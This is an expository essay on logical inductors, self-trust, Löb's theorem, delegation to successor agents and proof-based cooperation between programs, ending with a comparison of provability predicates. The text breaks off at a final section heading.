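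A trader is a rule that determines how many shares to buy or sell each day, given the prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficient if its strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems supplied so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded.

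A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the theorem "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

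A logical inductor is a computable market that no efficient trader exploits. Its prices converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent. If an efficient program writes down one theorem φₙ for each day n, then the theorem's price on that day, Pₙ(φₙ), tends to 1, even if the proof of φₙ appears long after day n. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying these theorems when their prices were low and waiting for the proofs.

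### How a program can set the prices

Prices and trades depend on each other. To keep traders from exploiting this circularity, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's purchases to change continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought one share below 50 cents and sold one share at any other price would make money whatever the price was. But a continuous trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must trade nothing at some price in between.

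For one trader on one day, the market can find suitable prices as follows:

1. Take any prices for the finitely many sentences that the trader might trade.
2. Add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at these prices, or subtract the number it would sell. Replace results above 1 with 1, and results below 0 with 0.
3. Look for prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that they exist because the adjustment is continuous.

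At such prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the market instead searches lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the truth values are. Over all days, the gains add up to less than $1.

A program lists all efficient traders and combines them into one large trader. Trader number k joins on day k. The program includes a copy of it for every whole-dollar budget b, reduces any trades that could exceed the budget, and gives the copy the weight 2^−(k+b). If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. But the market sets its prices each day to prevent the combined trader from exploiting it, so no efficient trader can.

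The 2013 believer had to assign exact probabilities to infinitely many sentences at once. A logical inductor needs only approximate prices for finitely many sentences each day, which a program can find by search. Its prices become coherent only in the limit, and no program can compute the limiting prices.

### What an inductor believes about its own prices

An inductor's prices are computable, so sentences of arithmetic can refer to them. The results on self-knowledge assume that the underlying theory can represent every computable function, as Q can.

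The introspection theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program writes down, with a range from aₙ to bₙ for each day n and a margin δₙ that shrinks to zero. On day n, the inductor's probability for "Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ" is close to 1 if Pₙ(φₙ) lies inside the range by more than δₙ, and close to 0 if it lies outside by more than δₙ. In both cases the error tends to zero as n grows. The theorem guarantees nothing when Pₙ(φₙ) is within δₙ of either end of the range.

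This is a computable version of the reflection condition, with near-certainty in place of certainty. It covers beliefs such as "I do not give φₙ a probability above 0.7". These beliefs are not exceptions to the rule that a consistent machine never proves "I do not prove p", because the probability the inductor assigns on a given day is the result of a finite computation, and PA can also prove its value by carrying out that computation. The inductor has the right belief on the same day, without waiting for the proof. "I do not prove p" is about infinitely many possible proofs, and introspection does not help with it.

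### A sentence with a threshold of 80 cents

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that is true if and only if its price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows.

If the price is 75 cents, χₙ is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 25 cents once the theory proves it. If the price is 85 cents, χₙ is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the 85 cents. So if the price differed from 80 cents by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many days, some trader could exploit the market.

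The price also cannot always be exactly 80 cents, because every χₙ would then be false and a trader could profit by selling one share a day. Instead, the price is just below 80 cents on some days and at or just above it on others. Suppose it is below 80 cents on 800 out of 1000 days, and a trader buys one share every day for about 80 cents. The trader gains 20 cents on each of those 800 days and loses 80 cents on each of the other 200, so the gains and losses are both $160. If the price were below 80 cents on 900 days, the buyer would gain $180 and lose only $80. If it were below 80 cents on only 700 days, a trader who sold one share every day would take in $800 and pay out $700.

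A probability of about 80% is appropriate because about 80% of these sentences are true. Strictly speaking, the theorem establishes only that the proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again; it may not settle there. No efficient trader can profit from predicting on which days the price will be below the threshold. By contrast, the believer of 2013 gives 30% to W, a single sentence that is false.

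### Trust in later prices

An inductor also has beliefs about its future beliefs. Its price for φₙ on day n is approximately the price it expects φₙ to have on a later day f(n), for suitable computable functions f. It does not, for example, give a sentence 40% today while expecting to give it 90% tomorrow. Again, the approximation becomes exact only as n grows.

The self-trust theorem is closer to "if I prove p, then p". Roughly, an inductor's probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current probability for φ is low.

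The theorem would be false if "above" meant a sharp cutoff. A counterexample is the sentence φ, "my price for φ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price is at least 50 cents, φ is false, so the inductor should not trust that price. The theorem therefore uses a gradual cutoff, which gives full weight to prices clearly above the threshold and only partial weight to prices just above it. An inductor can then trust its later prices in general and still recognise that they will be wrong about a paradoxical sentence.

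*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as "strong trust" in the inductor's own reasoning. It is stronger than the trust Löb's theorem allows, since the inductor need not already believe φ. But it concerns prices on particular days, and the old limits still apply to statements about proofs.

### Consistency within a bound and consistency outright

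The table compares PA with a logical inductor over PA, assuming that PA is sound. Here p is any sentence that PA does not prove, such as ⊥, and f is any computable function.

| Sentence | Does PA prove it? | What happens to the inductor's price? |
|---|---|---|
| "PA has no proof of ⊥ with at most f(n) symbols" | yes, for each n | the price on day n tends to 1 |
| "PA has no proof of p with at most f(n) symbols" | yes, for each n | the price on day n tends to 1 |
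| "PA is consistent" | no | it settles strictly between 0 and 1 |
| "PA does not prove p" | no | it settles strictly between 0 and 1 |
| "If PA proves p, then p" | no | it settles strictly between 0 and 1 |

The sentences in the first two rows are short and follow a pattern, so the inductor learns to believe them long before a check of all the PA proofs up to the bound could finish.

As Garrabrant and colleagues admit, growing confidence in bounded consistency is unimpressive by itself. A machine could achieve it by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But if an efficient program outputs an inconsistent theory each day, an inductor's probability that the day's theory is consistent tends to 0, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

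The prices in the last three rows cannot reach 0 or 1 because an inductor is never certain without proof, even in the limit. Suppose the price of "PA is inconsistent" tended to 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on, accumulating any number of shares while spending no more than $1. Because PA never refutes the sentence, some remaining assignment always makes every share worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

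By Löb's theorem, an inductor over PA therefore still becomes certain of an instance of "if I prove p, then p" exactly when PA proves p. It does not become certain of PA's consistency, because the second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove it. The inductor improves on PA in that it can give the other instances some positive probability, whereas PA does not prove them. The theorems do not guarantee that this probability is high.

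The inductor becomes confident that there is no contradiction within any computable bound, but never becomes certain that there is none at all. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that belief in a statement about all numbers should approach certainty as a reasoner sees all its instances confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can satisfy this demand and also become coherent in the limit. Using a different computable market would therefore not solve the problem.

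### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

One objection is that these theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices change on finitely many days, because traders can gain only a finite amount from finitely many mistakes, and exploitation requires unlimited gains.

We also cannot calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could tell us, for each sentence φ and each ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and checking its price against these days for smaller and smaller ε. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem. The price of any other sentence settles below 1, so for some ε it would be below 1 − ε on some day after the one given, which would show that the sentence is not a theorem. No program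 can decide which sentences are theorems, so no program can give us such days.

The construction implies one bound that holds every day. The combined trader never gains as much as $1, and its members' weighted losses total at most $2. So the copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars can never be more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. For trader number 100 with a budget of $1, this is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. The bound limits the trader's profits but not the number of mistakes in the prices, because a trader that has spent its budget must wait for proofs before it can buy again.

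Garrabrant and colleagues accept most of the objection. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but which resembles useful ones. Limiting traders to, say, n² steps on day n would give a faster inductor that recognises fewer patterns, but they do not work out how speed and accuracy trade off.

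The objection is especially serious for self-knowledge, because we usually want to know whether a machine is right about itself now. A market could assign 90% probability to every false statement about its own prices for the first million days and still be a logical inductor.

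## Agents that act on proofs about themselves

A cautious agent might take an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) whether such an agent could hand over control to a similar successor, which could hand over control to another, and so on.

### The Löbian obstacle

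Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam to keep the water below the top. It reasons in a theory T, which consists of PA and a complete description of the dam. *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* describes the setting as fully known, deterministic and closed, so the problem does not involve uncertainty about the world. Let Safe(b) mean that if the action b happens, the water stays below the top. The controller carries out b only if it has proved Safe(b), and doing nothing is harmless.

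The controller could open a gate itself, or it could switch on a new controller that finds proofs a thousand times faster. The new controller also uses T and follows the same rule. Handing over is an action, so the old controller must first prove that it is safe. It can't do this by working out each action the new controller will take, because then it would have no use for a new controller. It needs a general argument:

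1. If the new controller carries out b, then T proves Safe(b).
2. If T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
3. So everything the new controller does is safe.

The old controller can verify step 1 by reading the new controller's code. Step 2 has the form "if T proves p, then p", and T is also the old controller's own theory. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 for a particular b only if it already proves Safe(b). The old controller can therefore approve in advance only the actions that it has checked itself. The same problem arises if the new controller is the old one at a later time.

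### Trust that runs out

The argument works if the old controller uses a stronger theory than its successor. Let T+1 be T plus the axiom "if T proves p, then p" for every p, including formulas with a variable for the action. An agent that uses T+1 has step 2 as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that uses T. T+2 adds the same trust in T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+3 can build one that uses T+2, which can build one that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T. The agent that uses T cannot approve a successor that also uses T.

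An agent could start with T+ω, which combines T+1, T+2 and all the later theories. But its successor must use a single theory that the agent trusts, such as T+1000, and after that at most 1000 handovers remain. Larger ordinals only postpone the end. Alexander's chains of machines that know each other's programs and truthfulness must end for the same reason.

After each handover, some theorems can also no longer be proved. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching creature that grows new branches in response. For each height, PA proves that every strategy eventually kills a hydra of that height, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. PA+1 can, because PA proves that PA has a proof for each height, and PA+1 includes the assumption that what PA proves is true.

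### Attempts to stop the decline

One possible repair weakens the test so much that it permits every action. Suppose the controllers may carry out b if they prove OK(b), where OK(b) is true if b is safe or if T proves OK(b). A proof that b is provably acceptable would then be enough. But T proves □OK(b) → OK(b) from the definition, so by Löb's theorem it proves OK(b) for every b, including closing every gate during a flood. The safety condition makes no difference, and OK(b) is essentially Henkin's sentence.

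Another idea is a series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each theory assumes that the next one is sound, but not that it is sound itself. Since the theories follow the same pattern, raising every index in a T₀ proof by 1 gives a T₁ proof. T₀ can therefore prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. Since T₀ also assumes that T₁ is sound, it proves its own soundness and is therefore inconsistent.

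Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this series by having Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF. Each theory can check this condition for any particular number, but it can't prove it for all numbers, which raising every index would require. Every agent in the series can therefore approve the next, and all of them keep at least the strength of T. However, the repair also makes T₀ believe that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every number, T₀ itself would be inconsistent, so it concludes that the condition fails for some number.

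Another method, parametric polymorphism, lets all the agents use the same theory. It adds a constant κ for an unspecified number, with the axiom that if κ > 0 and the theory proves p, then p is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, if κ > 0 and a successor proves that an action is safe for κ days, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 days.

This theory is consistent because κ can be any ordinary number. If κ is 0, the axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, so the axiom is true when κ is n + 1.

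According to a comment on *Tiling Agents with Transfinite Parametric Polymorphism*, a later agent never discovers anything about κ, including whether it has run out, and can always build another agent like itself. But it's unclear what κ would mean to a real agent, which would know only that its trust extends κ steps, not how many steps that is.

Agents that don't require proof may avoid the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the problem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents can approve their successors, so Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. A logical inductor's trust in its later prices also avoids Löb's theorem, though only in the limit.

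### "Assertible" instead of "provable"

The mathematician Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, starts with the simpler problem of licensing one action. Suppose a machine may act once it has verified a sentence A. There are several situations in which it seems entitled to act but is not:

- **The assistant:** an assistant that uses the same theory reports that it has proved A. The machine knows only that A is provable, so it must go through the whole proof, although it knows how the check will turn out.
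- **The long proof:** the machine proves that A has a proof, but the proof is too long to write out.
- **The series:** A is "for every n, B(n)", and the machine has proved that it can prove B(n) for each n.
- **The alternative:** the machine has proved "A, or A is provable", but neither half separately.

A designer can handle the assistant and the long proof by letting □A license whatever A licenses, but this doesn't help with the series or the alternative. Ignoring the word "provable" altogether would go too far, because PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without "PA proves", this sentence becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

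Weaver adds a predicate, Assert(p), which means that p has a perfect rational justification. Such a justification is a proof in the ordinary sense of a convincing argument, whatever formal system it uses. Assertibility respects modus ponens, "A or B" is assertible exactly when A or B is, and "for every n, B(n)" is assertible exactly when every B(n) is. The axioms include p → Assert(p), but not the converse, Assert(p) → p. Adopting the converse would mean assuming that every justification is correct, including those that use the converse itself. The logic does not assume that every sentence containing Assert is either true or false.

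These omissions prevent a paradox. Let k be a sentence equivalent to ¬Assert(k). If k is true, it is assertible, which contradicts k, so the machine proves ¬k. It also proves that if k is assertible, then so is a contradiction. In ordinary logic, ¬k would imply Assert(k), so a contradiction would be assertible. With Assert(p) → p, the machine could go from ¬k to ¬Assert(k), and so to k, which contradicts ¬k. Without these principles, the machine can take neither step.

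Weaver's machine has the axioms of PA, the axioms for Assert, and one more axiom stating that all of these are assertible. It can then prove a single sentence about all of its theorems:

for every p, if I prove p, then p is assertible.

The proof is by induction on proof length. Every axiom is assertible, and modus ponens preserves assertibility. The machine also proves that its own consistency is assertible. By the argument behind Grobner's trivial selector, it proves that, for each number g, it can prove "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1". All of these sentences are therefore assertible, and so is the general statement that no number codes such a proof.

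This result, like the trivial selector, is no evidence that the machine's axioms are trustworthy. If we replace PA with PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the machine proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver shows that if the arithmetical axioms are true, the machine never proves a false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that such a sentence is assertible.

The machine still can't prove "if I prove p, then p" in general. Weaver instead changes the rule for acting so that Assert(p) licenses any action that p licenses. This resolves all four situations. For example, if the machine has proved "A, or A is provable", A is assertible in either case, so the machine may act. The step from "assertible" to "true", which would make the machine inconsistent if it were an axiom, occurs only in the rule for acting, which the designer has to justify from outside the system.

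### Why delegation is harder

The assistant only reports a proof, and the machine then takes one licensed action. A successor acts on its own, so the old controller must approve all of its possible judgements beforehand. With Weaver's axioms, the old controller can prove

"if I hand over, it is assertible that the water stays below the top."

But the rule for acting requires

"it is assertible that if I hand over, the water stays below the top."

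The axioms don't lead from the first sentence to the second, because they give no general way to move an implication inside Assert.

Weaver suggests that the new controller only prove theorems while the old controller opens and closes the gates. This reduces the problem to that of the assistant. For a machine that rewrites its own code, the same approach could mean protecting some parts of the code from changes.

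If successors must act, Weaver weakens the test for each agent but keeps the same theory for all of them. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, where "twice over" means that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. The second agent needs κ₂ levels, the third κ₃, and so on without end, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so forth. If the first agent knows that its successor will take some action, and only on a proof that meets the test for κ₂, it can add one level of assertibility and so meet its own test.

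But ordinary numbers can't decrease forever, so the κs can't all be ordinary. The agents also never prove that the goal will simply be achieved. Weaver admits that the system is nonstandard and thinks the problem, as posed, probably has no standard solution.

### Believing in soundness outside the logic

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem comes from treating an agent as just a formal logic. A logic can't guarantee that its symbols describe the world correctly. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling will draw false conclusions however well it reasons. Any agent that acts on its proofs must already assume that they fit its environment. The post places this assumption outside the logic and extends it to proofs from other agents. The old controller could then accept any valid proof in T, whether its own or its successor's.

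A commenter objects that this only produces a larger system that trusts T but not itself. The post's author answers that both agents can have the larger system as long as they accept only proofs in T. The commenter regards this as the same obstacle restated.

The objection holds for repeated handovers. Suppose the old controller trusts T from outside and approves a new controller that acts only on proofs in T. If the new controller considers building a third, it has no proof in T that this is safe, so it must rely on its own outside belief in T. But the old controller approved only actions that rest on proofs in T. The handover therefore works only once, as it does from T+1 to T. The post explains why people rely on proofs without first proving them reliable, but it does not give a design for an agent that can approve others like itself.

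### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In one version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against a program that follows the same rule and differs by a single space.

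DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs of at most k characters for one showing that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch (2016) calls this kind of cooperation much more robust, because it does not depend on how the opponent is written.

When DupocBot(k) meets a copy of itself, each seems to wait for a proof about the other. Let φ mean "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy", and let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. We can then reason as follows:

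1. If φ has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it.
2. The program then cooperates, so φ is true.
3. PA can verify steps 1 and 2 from the program's code, so it proves □ₖφ → φ.
4. By a bounded form of Löb's theorem, if k is large enough, φ has a proof of at most k characters.
5. Both copies find this proof and cooperate.

Without the limit k, the ordinary theorem is enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives this version for the program FairBot and credits the result to Bárász, Christiano and four colleagues. The statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy is another example of Henkin's sentence, since it is true if and only if PA proves it. But FairBot may search forever if there is no proof.

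The ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not apply directly to DupocBot(k). It requires □φ → φ for proofs of any length, but the program's code shows only that a proof of at most k characters would make φ true. If every proof of φ were longer than that, the program would not find one.

### The bounded form of Löb's theorem

The bounded theorem concerns a formula φ(k) with a variable k. Suppose PA proves, for all k above some number, that if φ(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then φ(k) is true. Critch showed that, under certain assumptions about the proof system, φ(k) then has a proof of at most k characters for every sufficiently large k.

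The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof length. Most of the reasoning is the same for every k, so it adds only a fixed number of characters. Applying it to a particular k requires writing that number, which takes about log₂ k binary digits (20 for a million). The length of the proof of φ(k) therefore grows only as some power of log k, so for large enough k the proof is shorter than k characters.

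The hardest part corresponds to D3. If a sentence has a proof of length ℓ, the proof system must be able to prove this fact with a reasonably short proof. Critch assumed that the length of this second proof is proportional to ℓ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem for a concrete system, in which the length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ. That is enough, because a polynomial in a power of log k is still bounded by a power of log k.

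"Large enough" could mean very large. When k is a million, (log₂ k)¹⁶ is about 6 × 10²⁰, and it stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². These figures are only illustrative, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for k as an open problem.

### A concrete system checked in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues use PA with two extra constants, one for cooperating and one for defecting. An axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They measure a proof's length in symbols. They formalized this system and their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program, the kernel, can check. The code has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. About 96,000 of those lines prove the theorem about how much work it takes to verify a proof. Readers don't need to trust the models, because the kernel checks every step, but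 they do need to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* left open what DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) do against each other, and the symmetry between the constants settles it. CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, so it is DupocBot(k) with the two actions exchanged. Exchanging the constants in any proof gives another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent does, and the system is sound, so it can't be the only one to cooperate. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

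Löb's theorem can also cause defection. DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Such a proof would make the program defect, and the sentence would then be true because the program would not be cooperating. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for large k, whatever the opponent does. DIMCID therefore defects even against a program that always cooperates, contrary to an example in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*.

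A program may also be unable to prove, within its search limit, what it will do when the search fails. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Because the system is sound, no such proof exists, so AntiBot defects. The true statement "AntiBot defects" resembles the Gödel sentence, except that it has a proof longer than k characters, because the search is finite.

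This limit leaves some matches undecided. Suppose DupocBot's opponent cooperates only because its own search of up to k characters has failed. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of that failure within its own limit. Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of 78 pairings of twelve programs. Each of the other nine depends on whether a search finds a certain true sentence. If it did, the system could prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of length about n, and whether it can is an open question.

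### What these agents know about themselves

Löb's theorem blocks delegation but supports cooperation because a proof of the sentence p makes p true only in the cooperation case. A proof that opening a gate is safe does not make it safe, so the controller needs a general reason to trust proofs. A short proof that DupocBot cooperates causes it to cooperate, so "if there is such a proof, it is correct" follows from the program's code, without assuming that DupocBot's reasoning is trustworthy in general.

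| Agent | What it knows or assumes about itself | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that uses T | its axioms and its rule for acting | the belief that whatever it proves is true |
| Agent that uses T+3 | that T+2 and the weaker theories prove only truths | the same trust in T+3 |
| Agent in the series with the ZF condition | that its successor's theory is trustworthy | a correct belief about ZF |
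| Agent that uses κ | that its proofs hold for one step fewer, if κ > 0 | the value of κ |
| Weaver's machine | that everything it proves is assertible | a general step from "assertible" to "true" |
| DupocBot(k) | its code, and what it does if its search succeeds | a general proof that its test is reliable |

A program that always defects makes the last entry precise. For each particular k, PA can prove that DupocBot(k) defects against this program, by checking every proof of at most k characters. But PA cannot prove that DupocBot(k) defects against it for every k, because that statement is equivalent to PA's consistency. If PA were inconsistent, then for some large k DupocBot(k) would find a proof that its opponent cooperates.

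## What would count as evidence that a machine knows itself

A machine that lists every formula has every self-belief that any other machine has, so finding such a belief on a machine's list is not evidence of self-knowledge. Better evidence would show that the belief is true, that it is really about the machine, that something other than the machine's assertion supports it, and that it would change correctly if the machine's program changed.

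### Which self-beliefs a run can confirm

If the machine has a true belief "I prove p", we can confirm it by running the machine for long enough, but no finite run confirms a true belief "I do not prove p". That requires a proof about the machine, which convinces only people who accept its assumptions. For example, Willard's proof that IS(PA) is consistent assumes that the axioms of PA are true.

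If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The resulting self-doubting machine shows how misleading a run can be, because it proves a falsehood without ever producing a contradiction. In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls a stronger result from his 1960 paper, that PA can interpret the self-doubting machine. A translation turns every theorem of the self-doubting machine into a theorem of PA, so a contradiction in the self-doubting machine would give a contradiction in PA.

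The self-doubting machine believes that it is inconsistent, and therefore believes "I prove p" for every sentence p. Each such belief is true only if p is one of its theorems.

Suppose an examiner asks for a proof of p each time the machine lists "I prove p". The machine eventually produces one if p is a theorem, but searches forever if p is 0 = 1. The number of confirmed beliefs keeps growing, and the examiner never establishes that any belief is false.

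The machine's logic is in order, since it meets the derivability conditions and is therefore a reasoner of Smullyan's type G. It even believes the principle of negative introspection, "if I do not prove p, I prove that I do not", because it believes that it proves everything. But the principle is false of the machine, which neither proves 0 = 1 nor proves that it does not prove 0 = 1. The machine also believes that it proves something false, since it proves both 0 ≠ 1 and "I prove 0 = 1".

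### Rosser's predicate

A belief can be true and still not be about what the machine proves. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of provability is the standard example. A sentence p is Rosser-provable if some number codes a proof of p and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬p. If PA is consistent, it never proves both p and ¬p, so the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the theorems of PA.

Yet PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable:

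1. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1. Let n be its code.
2. A proof of 0 = 1 with a code above n would not count, because a proof of the negation comes first.
3. PA checks the numbers below n one by one and finds that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.

*Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) gives this result for every Rosser predicate. PA checks only finitely many numbers, and the same check would succeed for an inconsistent machine whose first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1. So PA has not proved its own consistency, although it seems to have if we read "Rosser-provable" as "provable".

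One can also leave the predicate alone and change the machine. Whittle describes a variant of PA that accepts a proof of A only if no proof of the same length or shorter contradicts A. If PA is consistent, the variant has the same theorems, and it can prove its own consistency. Whittle objects that this trivialises the question. Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of arithmetic was inconsistent, but the same change would make it consistent without making it a good theory. We wanted to know whether the machine would be consistent without this restriction, and the variant is no better than PA at proving that it would.

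Whittle objects that Rosser's predicate is not about provability. With it, PA proves only that 0 = 1 lacks a property that happens to belong to the same sentences as provability. The objection is fair, but it needs a criterion for when a formula is about provability.

### Criteria for a provability predicate

One candidate is the Kreisel condition, which requires the machine to prove "p is provable" exactly when it proves p. *The provability logic of all provability predicates* (2022) does not use this condition to define provability predicates, because the standard predicate does not always satisfy it. For example, the self-doubting machine proves Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝) without proving 0 = 1, though its predicate describes its axioms and rules correctly. For predicates of the form "some number passes this mechanical check", the paper's own definition amounts to requiring that the predicate be true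 of exactly the theorems, and Rosser's predicate also meets this requirement.

The derivability conditions are stricter. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) treats them as necessary for expressing provability, but notes that the philosopher Michael Detlefsen disagrees. According to *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018), the conditions are meant to spell out the role a provability predicate plays in a theory.

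The three conditions do exclude Rosser's predicate. By Gödel's argument, a consistent machine cannot prove that 0 = 1 lacks a property that satisfies all three. It can prove that 0 = 1 lacks Rosser's property, so every Rosser predicate violates D2 or D3. Which of these it violates depends on the order in which one codes proofs. Claudio Bernardi, Franco Montagna and Toshiyasu Arai found Rosser predicates that satisfy D2, and Arai found others that satisfy D3. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs some that satisfy an older, differently worded list of conditions from Hilbert and Bernays, so whether the conditions exclude every Rosser predicate depends on which list one uses.

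But the three derivability conditions also admit "x is the code of a sentence", which has nothing to do with proof, and they probably exclude Q's own provability predicate, which describes Q exactly. In *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson*, Visser mentions a compromise in which one agrees with Kreisel that a machine must verify some properties of its provability predicate, but argues that requiring these three is too strict.

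Feferman studied how a formula describes the machine's axioms. The definition of a proof includes a formula for "x is an axiom", and we can choose that formula in different ways. One choice is the ordinary description of PA's axioms. Another is "x is an axiom of PA, and the axioms of PA up to x are consistent". If PA is consistent, both descriptions pick out the same axioms. For each particular axiom, PA can even prove that the axiom fits the second description, because PA can prove that the finitely many axioms up to that one are consistent.

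Under the second description, PA proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms. A proof of 0 = 1 would use finitely many axioms, and the largest of them fits the description only if the axioms up to it are consistent. But the proof would show that those axioms are inconsistent.

The trick goes further. Write □\* for provability from axioms that fit the second description. An argument that Whittle credits to a referee can be adapted to show that PA proves "I do not prove that I am consistent", if □\* counts as proving:

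1. Suppose □\*¬□⊥. A proof from fitting axioms is a proof in PA, so □¬□⊥.
2. PA can prove the second incompleteness theorem about itself, so □⊥ follows.
3. □⊥ means that some number passes a mechanical check, and PA can prove that any such truth is provable from fitting axioms. So □\*□⊥.
4. Together, □\*¬□⊥ and □\*□⊥ give □\*⊥, which PA has already refuted.

PA never proves anything of this kind with the ordinary predicate. D3 fails for predicates built on Feferman's pattern. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) gives the principles that these predicates satisfy, including D1, D2 and the principle behind step 3. D3 follows from these if a program can check whether the description fits, but no program can check in general whether axioms are consistent.

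*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) calls this sensitivity to the choice of formula the intensionality of the second theorem. It reports that Volker Halbach and Visser trace the problem to three choices: how to code sentences, which formula expresses the property, and how to construct the self-reference. An early choice can limit the later ones.

Whittle's own criterion is that a new predicate Pr expresses provability in a machine if whoever introduces it intends it to. One objection is that the rules of Φ(T) are also correct if Pr means a certain kind of truth, so the theorems do not show which notion the designer intended. Whittle replies that no theory forces its intended interpretation. To rule out the truth reading, we can usually add the axiom that some sentence is neither provable nor refutable.

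The designer's intention seems the right criterion for what a new symbol means, because the symbol has no other source of meaning. But someone who has only the machine's list cannot recover that intention. Intention is not enough for a formula of arithmetic, because calling Rosser's predicate "provability" does not change which numbers satisfy it.

A better way to test a formula is to apply the recipe that built it to other machines. For any machine we describe, even an inconsistent one, the ordinary recipe for Prov gives a predicate that holds of exactly that machine's theorems.

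| Property of p | D1 | D2 | D3 | Does PA prove that 0 = 1 lacks it? | Does the recipe pick out exactly the theorems of every machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p has a proof | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| p has a proof, with no earlier proof of ¬p (Rosser) | yes | in some versions | in some versions, but never together with D2 | yes | no, it fails for inconsistent machines |
| p has a proof from axioms that pass the consistency test | yes | yes | no | yes | no, it fails for inconsistent machines |
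| p is a sentence | yes | yes | yes | no | no, it fails for consistent machines |

The columns for D1 to D3 assume that the machine is PA and that PA is consistent. In the last column, the ordinary recipe also works for Q, whatever Q can prove about its own provability predicate.

### True beliefs without support

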